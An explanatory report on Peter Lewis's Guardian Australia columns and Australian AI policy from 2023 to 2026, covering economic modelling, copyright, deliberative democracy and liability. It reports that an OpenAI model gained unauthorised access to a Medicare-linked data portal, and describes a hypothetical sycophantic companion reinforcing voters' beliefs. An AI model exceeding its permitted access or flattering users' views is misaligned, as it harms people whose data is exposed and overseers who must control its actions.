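# Peter Lewis's Guardian Australia columns on the democratic regulation of AI

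## Who Peter Lewis is and the Australian policy he is arguing about

Peter Lewis is an Australian pollster and political consultant. He heads Essential, a progressive research and communications company that runs the Guardian Essential report, a regular opinion poll for Guardian Australia, the local edition of the British newspaper. He also writes a column for the paper, often to accompany new poll results. Since mid-2025 he has used the column to argue that a few technology companies are deciding how artificial intelligence (AI) enters Australian life, and that workers, citizens and elected governments should decide instead.

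Lewis writes mostly about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or video on request. The systems that write use large language models, programs that have learned the statistical patterns of language from enormous quantities of human writing. The columns repeatedly mention two American companies, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the rival system Claude. Australian officials call the most capable models at any given time "frontier" AI. The developer that builds a system is distinct from the deployer, the organisation that puts it into service, such as a bank or hospital, and from the person who uses it.

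### Career, podcast and earlier writing

Lewis was a journalist at The Daily Telegraph, a Sydney tabloid, and then a ministerial adviser before he set up his own consultancy, according to his speaker biography for the WOMADelaide festival talk *Big Tech, data ethics and bias in the age of algorithms*. Lewis (2026) writes in *I have always seen myself as ‘progressive’* that he has spent three decades in "the back rooms of progressive politics", and that he has worked with unions and political parties and on climate change, First Nations and disability causes.

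Lewis was writing about technology companies well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. His book *Webtopia*, on how the internet went wrong and how to repair it, came out in June 2018. He also founded the Centre for Responsible Technology at the Australia Institute, a left-leaning think tank, according to his MUP biography, *Peter Lewis*. He and Jordan Guiao, a research fellow at the centre, edited *The Public Square Project*, according to Monash University Publishing's biography of Guiao.

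In October 2021 a second progressive think tank, Per Capita, launched Burning Platforms, a podcast on the politics of technology that Lewis hosts. It was fortnightly at first and is now weekly. Its regular panellists include Lizzie O'Shea, chair of Digital Rights Watch, which campaigns on privacy and online rights. Lewis uses material from the podcast in his column. He cites O'Shea in his first AI column of 2025, and in the next he draws on an interview with Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales. The episode notes for Burning Platforms (2026) list Lewis as "Per Capita's Peter Lewis", which suggests he is affiliated with the think tank as well as his company.

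In March 2024, before he turned to AI, Lewis (2024) argued in *Disinformation continues to infect Australia’s body politic* that the conspiracy thinking of the Covid years had outlived the lockdowns, and that agreement on basic facts was eroding on subjects from energy to the regulation of vapes. He called for "guardrails": a viable news media, social media platforms free from state control, and enforceable election rules. He kept using the word when he moved on to AI. In June 2025 he extended his argument to work, writing that the companies that had done such damage to consumers through social media were now targeting workers.

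### The AI columns

These are the main columns, all from Guardian Australia:

- 30 June 2025: a defence of the Luddites, English textile workers of the 1810s who broke machines in a dispute over who would gain from them, in *How Can Australians Ensure AI Delivers on Its Hype?*
- 17 July 2025: an attack on OpenAI's economic blueprint for Australia, in *As we race headlong into our glorious AI-powered future*
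- 15 October 2025: on the language big technology companies use about regulation, in *Big Tech deploys Orwellian doublespeak to mask its democratic corrosion*
- December 2025: on the government's National AI Plan, which he set beside its ban on social media for under-16s, in *Albanese's Approach to Social Media and AI*
- March 2026: on driverless cars, and how developers, deployers and users should share the blame for harm, in *Without effective regulation of AI, society is facing a head-on collision*
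- 3 April 2026: on whether a progressive should want AI to advance at all, in the column that contains Lewis's account of his career
- 14 April 2026: on a month spent trying out Claude, and the case for certifying human writing, in *Could AI Write This Column?*

The October column also introduces deliberative democracy, which matters to his remedies. In this form of decision-making, ordinary citizens study and discuss a question before they recommend an answer, for example in a citizens' jury.

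The newspaper discloses under most of these columns that Essential did research for the Labor Party in the 2025 federal election. Labor, the centre-left party of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has governed since 2022. Lewis is therefore criticising a recent client, whereas a conflict of interest would usually lead a writer to favour one. His position does favour the unions, which he has worked with and describes as Labor's "core union constituents", because he wants AI policy to give workers and their representatives more power. None of the bylines mentions his union work, though he mentions it in the text of the 3 April column.

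The bylines also differ on what Essential does for the newspaper. In June, July and December 2025 they describe its research as "qualitative", which normally means focus groups and long interviews, but in March 2026 they call it "quantitative", which means surveys that count answers. "Quantitative" is right for the work readers see, because the Guardian Essential report is a poll with set questions and percentages. Lewis describes framing some of those questions himself about two weeks before he files his monthly column. The byline of 3 April 2026 applies "qualitative" to the Labor research instead, so the earlier bylines most likely attached the word to the wrong client. Essential may also run focus groups for the newspaper. But a reader who trusted the 2025 wording could easily miss that the poll figures printed with a column came from the columnist's own company.

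### Australian AI policy from 2023 to 2026

Lewis wrote all of the columns listed above before July 2026, when the government changed course on AI. It had already changed course once.

The first phase began in 2023, when the government held a public consultation on whether existing law could cope with AI. Early in 2024 it concluded that the law often could not prevent harm in high-risk uses. In September 2024, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Australian Government, 2024) formally proposed ten mandatory guardrails, legal duties that would bind anyone developing or deploying AI in a high-risk setting. They included testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge a decision that affected them. *Responsible use of AI* (Robinson and Dawson, 2024), a law firm's summary, describes the aim as preventing harm before people interact with an AI system or become subject to one. Much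 existing law instead offers a remedy once the damage is done.

Ministers had not settled the details. They asked the public how to define "high-risk" and what form the legislation should take. On the same day, 5 September, they released a voluntary standard for businesses, according to Chambers' *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia* (2024). The public had until 4 October to reply.

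In 2025 the government's focus shifted from the guardrails to productivity, the amount an economy produces for each hour of work. After Labor won re-election that May, the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, made productivity his theme. On 4 August he made the optimistic case for AI in *Australia shouldn't fear the AI revolution* (2025), published in The Guardian, which also publishes Lewis. Chalmers had co-written a 2017 book on what technological change would mean for Australian workers. The same month, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended AI-specific law only as a last resort. It reasoned that existing law already covered many of the harms and that badly designed new rules could discourage businesses from using the technology. It wanted the government to look for gaps in current law first and to hold off on the guardrails in the meantime.

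In October 2025 Lewis wrote that a "gap analysis" of existing laws would be "perfectly sensible" if the technology industry were not a law unto itself. He also thought ministers favoured this approach partly to avoid a trade war with the United States, where most of the big AI companies are based, though they were less open about that motive.

The government officially dropped the mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025, saying that Australia's existing legal frameworks were already strong, as the Australian news site Crikey (2025) reported. It instead offered possible minor changes to the law and a new AI Safety Institute with $30 million. More broadly, the plan aimed to promote local AI innovation and build a technology-driven economy that protected workers' interests. Lewis thought the plan was "feeble".

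Two further steps followed in March and April 2026. The government first published expectations for large datacentres, the warehouses of computers on which AI systems run. About a week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Canberra and became the first to sign up to them, according to Lewis. Anthropic and the government also signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of shared intentions that neither side can enforce. Its stated aims included tracking the progress of frontier AI, promoting safety and supporting a domestic industry. A voluntary agreement was attractive to a government that wanted foreign investment and had just decided against new law, but Lewis objected that it bound nobody.

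On 15 July 2026, in a speech at the University of Sydney titled *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese announced that some of the rules would become compulsory. He promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would turn the March expectations into a single mandatory framework. He drew partly on the example of social media, asking his audience to imagine that the world had set limits on the platforms a decade earlier, when it first grasped the risks. He said Australia still had that chance with AI. He also argued that Australia had bargaining power, because AI needs land, energy and computing capacity, and the country has plenty of land and sunlight. But he said a government that waits until companies have built "whatever they want, wherever they want" will find it hard to reopen negotiations.

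Albanese also said that no government could "press pause", and that he did not want one to. He did not intend to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment altogether. He presented the standards as constraining investors but also benefiting them through clearer rules and faster approvals.

The firmest commitments concerned datacentres. Owners of the next generation of large datacentres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, and supply at least as much energy to it as they took out. They would also have to limit their water use. On copyright, Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, including over the price. In a media release with the same title as the speech, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said they expected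 to legislate early in 2027. To coordinate the work, the prime minister set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department's page, *Office of AI*, adds a second task, to "unlock AI training in Australia", so the same office is writing rules for the industry and trying to attract it.

Lawyers and academics read the announcement somewhat differently. *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Baker McKenzie, treated it as a significant shift. Lander & Rogers, another law firm, judged that regulation was "firmly back on the agenda" but thin on detail. A commentary from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, called it a good starting point but also a decision against hard regulation such as mandatory guardrails. Both readings are reasonable, since Albanese was making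 rules compulsory for datacentres but not advancing the 2024 guardrails for high-risk uses.

On 20 July six ministers, including Wells and Rishworth, published *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a list that singled out young people. Parliament appointed a joint committee on AI on 20 August. In September the government issued a consultation paper on the standards. According to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026), it covered datacentres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier models, including a duty to report incidents. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reported that consultation was under way in early October.

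By then a security breach had changed the argument. OpenAI had told the government that in June one of its models gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. Ministers commissioned a rapid review in September. On 10 November they released and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One was to consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and "misaligned" behaviour, in which a model acts against its makers' intentions. Another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

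Albanese announced the same day that every frontier AI company operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of its models, maintain security controls from development to use, and notify the government quickly of incidents. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the package as the government's response to the Medicare breach. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) notes that it came amid wider unease after a string of hacking incidents involving AI companies.

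At the start of December 2026 these are still plans. The government intends to bring the standards to Parliament early in 2027, and it has released draft bills on privacy and on a digital duty of care. A narrower duty will apply to deployers sooner. From 10 December, Neely explains, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies when they have arranged for a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect a person. The rest of the new regime, as ministers have described it so far, applies mainly to datacentre owners and the developers of frontier models. An employer or bank that uses AI in a high-risk decision would still not face the ten duties that the government proposed in 2024.

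## How Lewis says AI companies gain and keep power

Lewis developed his account of corporate power in several columns between July 2025 and April 2026. He argues that AI companies decide what a country should want from the technology, take the writing, art and personal data they need to build it, describe the result as inevitable, and persuade elected governments to accept it. He offers different evidence for each step, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

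### OpenAI's plan for Australia

A large OpenAI delegation visited Australia in the week the company released its economic blueprint for the country, *AI in Australia* (2025). Capital Brief's *OpenAI season* described the visit as part of what looked like a lobbying campaign. The blueprint made ten proposals, including tax incentives for businesses that adopt AI, AI lessons in schools, easier government purchasing of AI, and more datacentres with affordable renewable power. OpenAI sells to businesses, schools and governments, so it would gain directly from several of these.

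Lewis called OpenAI's proposals self-serving. He thought it worse that a company was setting Australia's agenda at all, "defining rather than responding to our collective needs". He accepted OpenAI's comparison of AI with electricity, then asked whether anyone would let a power company set the rules for electrical safety.

That works as a warning about conflicts of interest, but it fits the blueprint less well, because OpenAI was making proposals that ministers could refuse, and power companies do help to draft electrical standards, alongside regulators and other groups. Lewis's stronger point is that a country should start with problems that people have identified for themselves, whereas OpenAI started with a technology and asked what Australia would have to change to make the most of it. He suggested that smaller models designed for a purpose might use less energy and eliminate fewer jobs.

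Lewis's summary of OpenAI's requests is rough in places. He wrote that the public would bear the energy and water costs of datacentres. He had grounds for saying this about energy, since OpenAI asked for federal guarantees for AI infrastructure and more public underwriting of power storage and transmission lines, but it asked only for better joint planning on water. Lewis also said that fast-tracked building would harm the energy transition, whereas OpenAI wanted the government to speed up the transmission lines that the transition needs. He quoted OpenAI as wanting to "streamline and update copyright law", but the published wording is "update and modernise", which means much the same.

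### What the $115 billion figure measures

OpenAI forecast that AI would add $115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030, or about $3,925 per person. It took the number from Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia's report *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023). The modellers went through the tasks in every occupation and judged that generative AI could automate 22 per cent of working hours and assist with another 22 per cent. They then estimated how much of that potential businesses would use by 2030, based on how the internet had spread in Australia. The estimated gain was $45 billion a year with slow adoption and $75 billion with medium adoption. OpenAI cited only the $115 billion from the fastest scenario, in which businesses used AI for a third of the suitable hours.

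Lewis dismissed the estimate as "crude calculations of hours saved at work", with nothing subtracted for lost jobs. He is mostly right about the hours, since $80 billion of the total comes from higher productivity and the rest from better quality, new businesses and new jobs. He is half right about the lost jobs. The modellers excluded automated hours that workers could not put to other use, but they did not subtract the income that laid-off workers would lose. Microsoft and the Tech Council themselves wrote that Australia would see the full benefits only if net employment held steady.

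Lewis was still attacking the government's reliance on "industry-funded modelling" in December 2025, and on "industry-sponsored modelling" the following April. But in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which is outside the industry, had published a very similar estimate of $116 billion. It explained its method that December in its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025).

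The Commission started from a low estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect, 4.6 per cent, by the efficiency gain in that activity, 11.5 per cent. This gave a ten-year rise of 0.53 per cent in multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and capital together. The Commission thought both numbers were too low. It raised the share of activity to 14 per cent because computing costs are falling and many firms can buy a ready-made AI service. It also raised the efficiency gain to 16.4 per cent, assuming that AI would sometimes save on equipment and office space as well as labour. Multiplying the two gives 2.3 per cent. The Commission then divided by labour's share of national income, 53 per cent, to get a rise of about 4.3 per cent in labour productivity and in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything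 the economy produces.

The Commission's figure of $116 billion in extra GDP "over the next decade" is best read as the amount by which annual output would be higher after ten years of AI use. Australia's GDP was $2.67 trillion in 2023–24, and 4.3 per cent of that is roughly $116 billion. If the figure were a ten-year total, as the wording suggests, it would be about a tenth the size of OpenAI's forecast. OpenAI's figure is also annual. The main difference is that OpenAI expected the gain by 2030 and the Commission expected it around 2035.

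In *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025), published by the University of Sydney, Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, also mainly questioned how quickly AI would produce economic gains. He cited research that found about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for less than 5 per cent of working hours, and that labour productivity had risen by less than 1 per cent. Computers and the internet took decades to have their full economic effect, and Gal saw little reason to expect AI to be faster. He also noted that OpenAI blamed Australia's productivity gap with the United States on low investment in digital technology without offering evidence for the link.

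Lewis is therefore wrong to suggest that the economic case rests on industry modelling alone. The Commission's work has one distant connection to OpenAI, whose researchers co-wrote the study behind Acemoglu's figure for how many tasks AI could affect. But the Commission chose its own assumptions and published them, along with a warning about "considerable uncertainty". A productivity gain of only 0.5 per cent, close to Acemoglu's estimate of the gain, would be worth about $26 billion. Information Age's *OpenAI spruiks $142b AI opportunity for Australia* reported on modelling, funded by OpenAI and prepared with a committee of industry bodies, that put the possible gain higher, at up to $142 billion a year by 2030.

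None of these totals shows who would receive the money, which is the question Lewis cares about most. Black, who runs the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, offers evidence against Lewis's claim that AI is already destroying jobs. His article *Over-regulation would strangle Australia’s AI ambitions* cites a government finding from July 2026 that AI had had no significant effect on overall employment growth. He also says software development roles had grown by 25 per cent. This is good evidence against a general collapse in work, but an overall figure could hide a fall in openings for beginners, the group Lewis worries about most.

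### Creators' work and users' data

Lewis often says that AI companies have stolen from creators. In April 2026 Lewis gave the example of Anthropic, which agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle a claim by American authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled, in June 2025, that training a model on books was fair use under American law. "Stolen" is a reasonable word for how Anthropic obtained those copies, but whether training itself wrongs an author is still disputed.

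In July 2025 Lewis warned that industry groups were pushing for a general right to mine Australians' data. The government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training that October, and in December the Productivity Commission called any change to copyright law premature and recommended three years of monitoring. It is less certain how much this helps creators. *Regulating AI the right way*, by two of the commissioners (King and Abramson 2025), pointed out that companies train the largest models overseas, where Australian copyright law does not apply. The ADM+S Centre found in July 2026 that the government was still working out how to get payments to the actual creators. The government also excluded AI from its revamped News Bargaining Incentive, a scheme meant to make digital platforms pay for news, according to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS 2026).

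The other input is personal data. In October 2025 Lewis wrote that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had begun using people's conversations with its chatbot to target advertising. He feared a loop in which the company builds a profile of each user from their prompts, then uses it to keep them talking and producing more data. His second example was a pendant called Friend, which records its wearer's conversations and movements so that an AI companion can send supportive text messages.

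Lewis also thinks people come to depend on these products. In the July column he called ChatGPT "intellectual heroin", saying it makes users feel cleverer while making them less clever. An edit about an hour later changed the phrase to "intellectual crack". He said studies linked large language models to cognitive decline, and mentioned one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

In that study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people from universities in the Boston area to write short essays while wearing caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used neither. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and the unaided group showed the strongest. Most of the ChatGPT users could not accurately quote a sentence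 from the essay they had just written. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the researchers swapped the conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote without it showed weaker connectivity than practised unaided writers.

Lewis accurately wrote that the study found "lower brain engagement", but the study did not show cognitive decline. A person who hands over part of a task may be doing less work at that moment, and the researchers did not test whether anyone's general abilities had fallen. The sample was small, especially in the fourth session, and everyone did the same kind of writing with the same tool. The researchers asked journalists not to report that ChatGPT made people "dumb", but in December Lewis wrote that intensive use "seems to be making people dumber".

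### Inevitable progress and "state control"

Lewis believes that the AI industry gets much of its political influence through language. In October he wrote that the industry used its "hype machine" to present progress as inevitable and resistance as futile, and that companies invoked "freedom" to avoid accountability and dismissed regulation as "state control". Lewis sees regulation as how a society expresses its collective will, so he calls the industry's usage Orwellian because it makes a democratic decision sound like oppression.

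OpenAI's blueprint only partly fits this description. The company criticised commentators who treat nations as "passive recipients of inevitable change" and urged Australia to make deliberate choices. But it treated the decision to adopt AI as already made. The choices it had in mind were all about how to adopt AI quickly, and it warned that a country that held back would risk "falling behind".

Lewis does not name anyone who has called regulation "state control", and the leading Australian opponents of new AI law use milder terms. Black supports the idea of national standards but warns that if Australia over-regulates, "the opportunity will pass us by". King and Abramson share the Commission's preference for existing law, but still wanted government to strengthen it where AI exposes gaps. Lewis could answer that an argument for waiting has the same effect however politely it is made, and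 he did write that "doing nothing is actually doing something". But calling the opponents' argument doublespeak does not address whether they are right about which laws would work.

AI companies also often talk about the dangers of their own products, including existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some critics see this as a tactic. Kayser-Bril (2026) argued in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies flood public debate with possible future risks, whereas tobacco companies in the 1950s responded to damaging science by asking for more research.

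In his column of 3 April 2026, Lewis credited Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with being open about his fears, but complained that Amodei predicts the loss of up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs "yet carries on regardless". Lewis also thought the image of a responsible AI company was "manna from heaven" for a government caught between its enthusiasm for AI and the worries of unions, artists and parents. On this view, a company's warnings about AI make it a more attractive partner for government, whether or not they are sincere.

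Warnings can also lead to rules that bind the companies, such as the safeguards the Australian government announced after the Medicare breach. Those rules target frontier developers rather than everyday uses of AI, so a critic such as Kayser-Bril could still object that the more dramatic risks got most of the attention.

### One voter, three products

The October column gives Lewis's most concrete example of how AI could damage democracy. He imagines an election in which a political group buys advertising inside a chatbot. The advertisement leads a voter to fake videos that present the group's version of events and are aimed at people like that voter. The voter then discusses this version with an AI companion, which agrees with it. A sycophantic companion would do this even if it were not part of the plot, because it tells users what they already seem to believe. Lewis fears that each voter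 would end up in a private version of the campaign, and that people would find it harder to act together.

Part of Lewis's scenario has come closer to reality since he wrote. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It said it would keep them away from conversations about politics, and Meta said it would not use chats about political views to target advertising. Those promises rule out the most direct way to run the campaign Lewis imagined, but the companies made them voluntarily and could change them. Meta's plan also differs from the one in his example, because it uses conversations to choose the advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram.

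Lewis had in mind fake videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which he said had "no discernible positive use case". OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app, but other companies sell video generators. Australian law offers limited protection. At the 2025 federal election, political advertisements had to name who had authorised them but could legally contain false claims. The companion is the least certain part of Lewis's scenario. He offers no evidence that a flattering chatbot would harden a voter's political beliefs, or that the three products together would do more than each would alone. He describes something that could happen and deserves attention before an election, but he does not show that it is "just the next step", as he claims.

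### Winning over governments

In the October column, Lewis calls the relationship between technology companies and the state "techno-fascism", a term he takes from the historian Janis Mimura. In *Planning for Empire* (2011), she applied it to wartime Japan, where officials, military planners and industrial managers tried to run the economy under a single plan, first in occupied Manchuria and then at home. Lewis summarises it as a union of industry and government that overrides liberal norms and in which individuals give up their own interests for a "predetermined greater good".

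Nearly all of Lewis's evidence is American. He points to the technology executives in the front row at Donald Trump's inauguration, the government databases collected by Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, and the billionaires who backed Vice-President JD Vance. He describes the Australian government as "frozen in the headlights". A government that cannot decide what to do is not building a union with industry, so the label doesn't fit his own description. Mimura's officials also directed companies towards the state's goals, whereas Lewis complains that companies are directing the Australian state. A more accurate but still serious charge would be weak regulation and effective lobbying.

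In December 2025 Lewis made that charge about the National AI Plan. He wrote that dropping the mandatory guardrails was a triumph for companies whose local allies had "captured government with their fairytales of abundance". He also compared the plan with the ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which came into force the same week. In his view, ministers were protecting children from one set of products while welcoming "more powerful and untested" ones from the same industry.

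He also criticised the ban for its "shallowness". He argued that it let platforms keep capturing and selling the attention of everyone older, and might even make teenagers look forward to getting an algorithmic feed. He is right about what the law does, because an age limit does not change what a platform may do to a user who is 17 or 40. The government's draft digital duty of care could eventually cover adults too.

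There is some evidence of close ties between the industry and the government. OpenAI hired Kate Pounder, a former chief executive of the Tech Council, to handle its policy work in Australia. Gal's University of Sydney article notes that she is also a former business partner of Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy. These ties show access, but not that lobbying caused the government to drop the guardrails, since the Productivity Commission had recommended much the same course for its own reasons. The Business Council welcomed the commission's advice as a "sensible middle ground approach", according to the Albany Advertiser's *AI productivity roundtable*.

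Later decisions also make "captured" hard to defend, because a captured government would probably not have made them. The government refused the copyright exception, and in July 2026 it said that the owners of large new datacentres would have to pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. In November it promised a regulator with significant penalties. The July announcement did not satisfy Lewis (2026), who again called for guardrails in *AI may be the toughest challenge Anthony Albanese faces this term* on the day of Albanese's speech. Pearls and Irritations' *Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens* (2026) made a similar criticism.

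Ministers reject the idea that they must choose between the industry and the public. Inside Story quoted Charlton as saying of regulation and opportunity, "You have to do both together, or you will achieve neither." On the opportunity side, the Treasury (2026) estimated in September that companies had $150 billion of datacentre investment in the pipeline to 2030, about 5 per cent of a year's GDP.

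The companies seemed comfortable with the July standards. Riley (2026), in *‘Let it rip’ AI approach would tear society apart*, described big tech's reaction as "universally positive" and took it as a sign that clear rules would attract investment. Lewis's account suggests instead that the companies expected the rules to cost them little. The November duties, which include outside evaluations and penalties, should be a better test of how comfortable the companies are with regulation.

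## What Lewis wants done: workers, citizens, law and a slower pace

Ministers announced plans in November 2026 for a new regulator to police the frontier AI companies. Lewis wants workers and ordinary citizens to have power over AI as well. He also wants companies to test their products before release and, since late 2025, the technology to advance more slowly. He usually makes clear who should have a say but is vague about what would happen if a company or a minister ignored them.

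### Workers and the Luddites

In June 2025 Lewis complained about people who preface their support for AI regulation with "I'm no luddite, but". He thinks this concedes too much, because the Luddites were fighting over power, not against technology itself. In his account, which comes from Brian Merchant's book *Blood in the Machine*, textile workers in northern England asked factory owners to share the gains from machines that were replacing skilled jobs. When the owners refused, the workers broke the machines and burned factories for five years, until the British government sent in troops and executed many of the rebels or transported them to Australia.

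Jim Chalmers, the treasurer, drew a more optimistic lesson from the same industry in *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution* (The Australian Financial Review, 2026). He wrote that a textile worker in 1760 spun one thread at a time, and that by 1800 a worker could operate a machine that spun 400, while Britain's cotton output rose tenfold. Chalmers and Lewis can both be right, since output figures don't show who received the money. But the Luddites are an awkward model for anyone who wants "a seat at the table", because they never got one. Lewis credits later labour laws to the workers' organisations that came after them.

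Lewis also draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, for the idea that productivity comes from giving workers new tools, connections and markets. He calls the stocking frame and the spinning jenny "crudely extractive" and says the steam engine opened up opportunity for two centuries. This contrast is too simple, because steam engines also drove the textile mills. In their book *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that a technology's results depend on what its owners use it for and how much bargaining power workers have. Their argument supports Lewis's case for giving workers more power better than his contrast between inventions does.

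In the June column, Lewis asks for three things that would give workers increasing degrees of power. A seat at the table means employers hear what workers think. A "right to guide the way it is used" might let workers change an employer's plans. The "capacity to develop and enforce redlines" would let them stop a use of AI. Most Australian awards, which set minimum conditions for an industry or occupation, already require employers to consult staff about major technological change, but only after the employer has made a definite decision. A power to enforce limits would go far beyond that. Lewis does not say whether it would come from workplace bargaining, a tribunal or a new law.

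His economic argument is that workers who trust a technology and share in its benefits will give its makers better feedback, which makes the technology more valuable. This is plausible, though he offers no evidence beyond the history. Unions put more weight on fairness. The SDA's *AI For All of Us* (2026), a report from the retail workers' union, argued that political choices would decide the outcome and that working people had won earlier gains through their unions. In DFAT's *Sky News First Edition*, a television transcript, one speaker objected to an assistant minister that Labor's approach meant "more power to the union movement" at the expense of businesses. The minister gave the example of a workplace where AI eliminated many administrative jobs.

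### Does the Accord support him?

Lewis's Australian precedent is the Prices and Incomes Accord, an agreement between Labor and the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) that began in 1983 and was renewed several times until 1996. Unions held back wage claims, and in return the government expanded the "social wage", meaning public benefits such as Medicare and, later, compulsory retirement savings. Lewis calls Australia's last great productivity surge "the product of the accord". Albanese also referred to this period in July 2026, when he opened his AI speech by saying that Australia had made a different choice from Thatcher's Britain and Reagan's America.

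The dates are a problem for Lewis, because productivity grew slowly for much of the 1980s, when the Accord was at its strongest, and surged in the 1990s. Economists generally give more credit to lower tariffs, stronger competition, workplace-level bargaining and the spread of computers. Some doubt how much of the surge was real, and suspect that people were simply working harder. The Accord did help indirectly, by maintaining union support while the government opened up the economy and, in its later versions, by tying pay rises to changes in how people worked. It is fair to say that the Accord made some of the reforms politically possible, but the phrase "the product of" overstates its role.

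Workers' real wages also fell for much of the 1980s under the Accord, and a modern version might involve similar wage restraint. The ACTU could bargain for a large part of the workforce in 1983, when about half of employees belonged to a union, but by 2024 about one in eight did.

By April 2026 Lewis himself had become less sure of the Accord period. He wrote of "the human cost of whole industries being obliterated" and of the concentration of wealth that followed globalisation. In *We Need to Talk About Progress*, a version published in his Burning Platforms podcast newsletter, he added that the reforms had worked "by many economic measures", a line that is not in the Guardian text. He has not explained how these doubts affect his use of the Accord as a model for AI.

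### Citizens' juries and Taiwan

In October 2025 Lewis argued that Australia's three-year elections are too slow for a technology that changes so quickly. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* similarly argues that periodic elections alone no longer guarantee responsive government, and draws on citizens' assemblies in Paris and Canada. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) reports an experiment with a citizens' jury on the ethics of AI, held to bring in the experience of people the technology affects.

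Lewis's own example is Taiwan. He writes that Audrey Tang was digital minister when Uber arrived there, and used a series of "citizen juries" to work out the rules the company would have to follow. The consultation actually took place in 2015, before Tang was a minister, and it was mainly an online exercise, not a series of juries. Volunteer programmers, including Tang, ran it with government backing on a platform called vTaiwan, and anyone could join. Participants used Polis, a program that shows people short statements, asks them to agree, disagree or pass, and groups them by how they voted. Statements that won support across the groups set the agenda for a public meeting of officials, Uber and taxi associations.

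A citizens' jury is smaller and slower. Its organisers usually choose members by lot, so that they resemble the population, and give them days to hear evidence. Wright had just been part of a citizens' assembly when he wrote seminar slides on the two methods. He judged the assembly's task "much greater than exploring issues, perspectives, reasons" and thought decision-makers raised the stakes by promising to respond to citizens' recommendations.

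The Taiwanese consultation was not binding, but it mattered because the government wrote much of the agreement into new rules for app-based taxis in 2016 and was prepared to enforce its transport laws. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after heavy fines, then returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental companies. The example supports public deliberation, but only when the state is also willing to punish a company.

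Deliberation may not solve the problem of speed. A jury can report well before the next election, but it takes months to organise, and AI companies now release major models within weeks of one another. Juries would be more useful for questions that outlast any single model, such as whether companies should sell AI companions to children. Online consultation is quicker and reaches more people, though those who join may not be typical of the public.

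Lewis also cites the British academic Dan McQuillan, whose book *Resisting AI* calls for workers' and community councils. Lewis wants such councils to have "a real say" over AI in workplaces, schools and communities, but he does not say who would sit on them or whether they could overrule a school principal or an employer. He has a stake in this area. Per Capita's *How Can Democracy Survive AI?* (2025) describes him as the founder of Civility, a "collaborative engagement platform". The Guardian bylines of June 2025 and April 2026 do not mention Civility.

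### Cars, medicines and shared blame

Lewis wrote in the October column that if AI were a car or a new medicine, its effects "would be tested and modelled" before anyone released it to the public. His March 2026 column, *Without effective regulation of AI, society is facing a head-on collision*, starts from Bruce Holsinger's novel *Culpability*, in which a self-driving car hits another vehicle and the survivors wonder who is to blame. The blame could lie with the people who designed, deployed or used the technology.

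His history of the car undercuts what he wrote in October. By his figures, cars had killed 60 million people worldwide by the end of the 20th century, including 200,000 in Australia, and the rules developed as the deaths mounted. In 1970 the Australian state of Victoria became the first place in the world to make wearing a seatbelt compulsory. Because cars were regulated late, medicines are a much better example of testing before release.

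Lewis's main point in March was that each party ended up with its own duties. He does not name a deployer in his history of the car, but a taxi or freight company is the nearest equivalent. The duties carry over to AI roughly as follows:

| Party | Duty with cars | Counterpart with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Builds a safe vehicle and submits it to testing against national standards | The developer tests a model before release and lets outsiders check it |
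| Deployer | Maintains its fleet and gives drivers safe rosters | A bank, hospital or employer checks that the system suits the task and answers for the results |
| Driver | Holds a licence, keeps to the speed limit and doesn't drink or text | The user learns the system's weaknesses and checks its answers |
| State | Sets the rules, licenses drivers and punishes breaches | A regulator sets standards, investigates incidents and fines companies |

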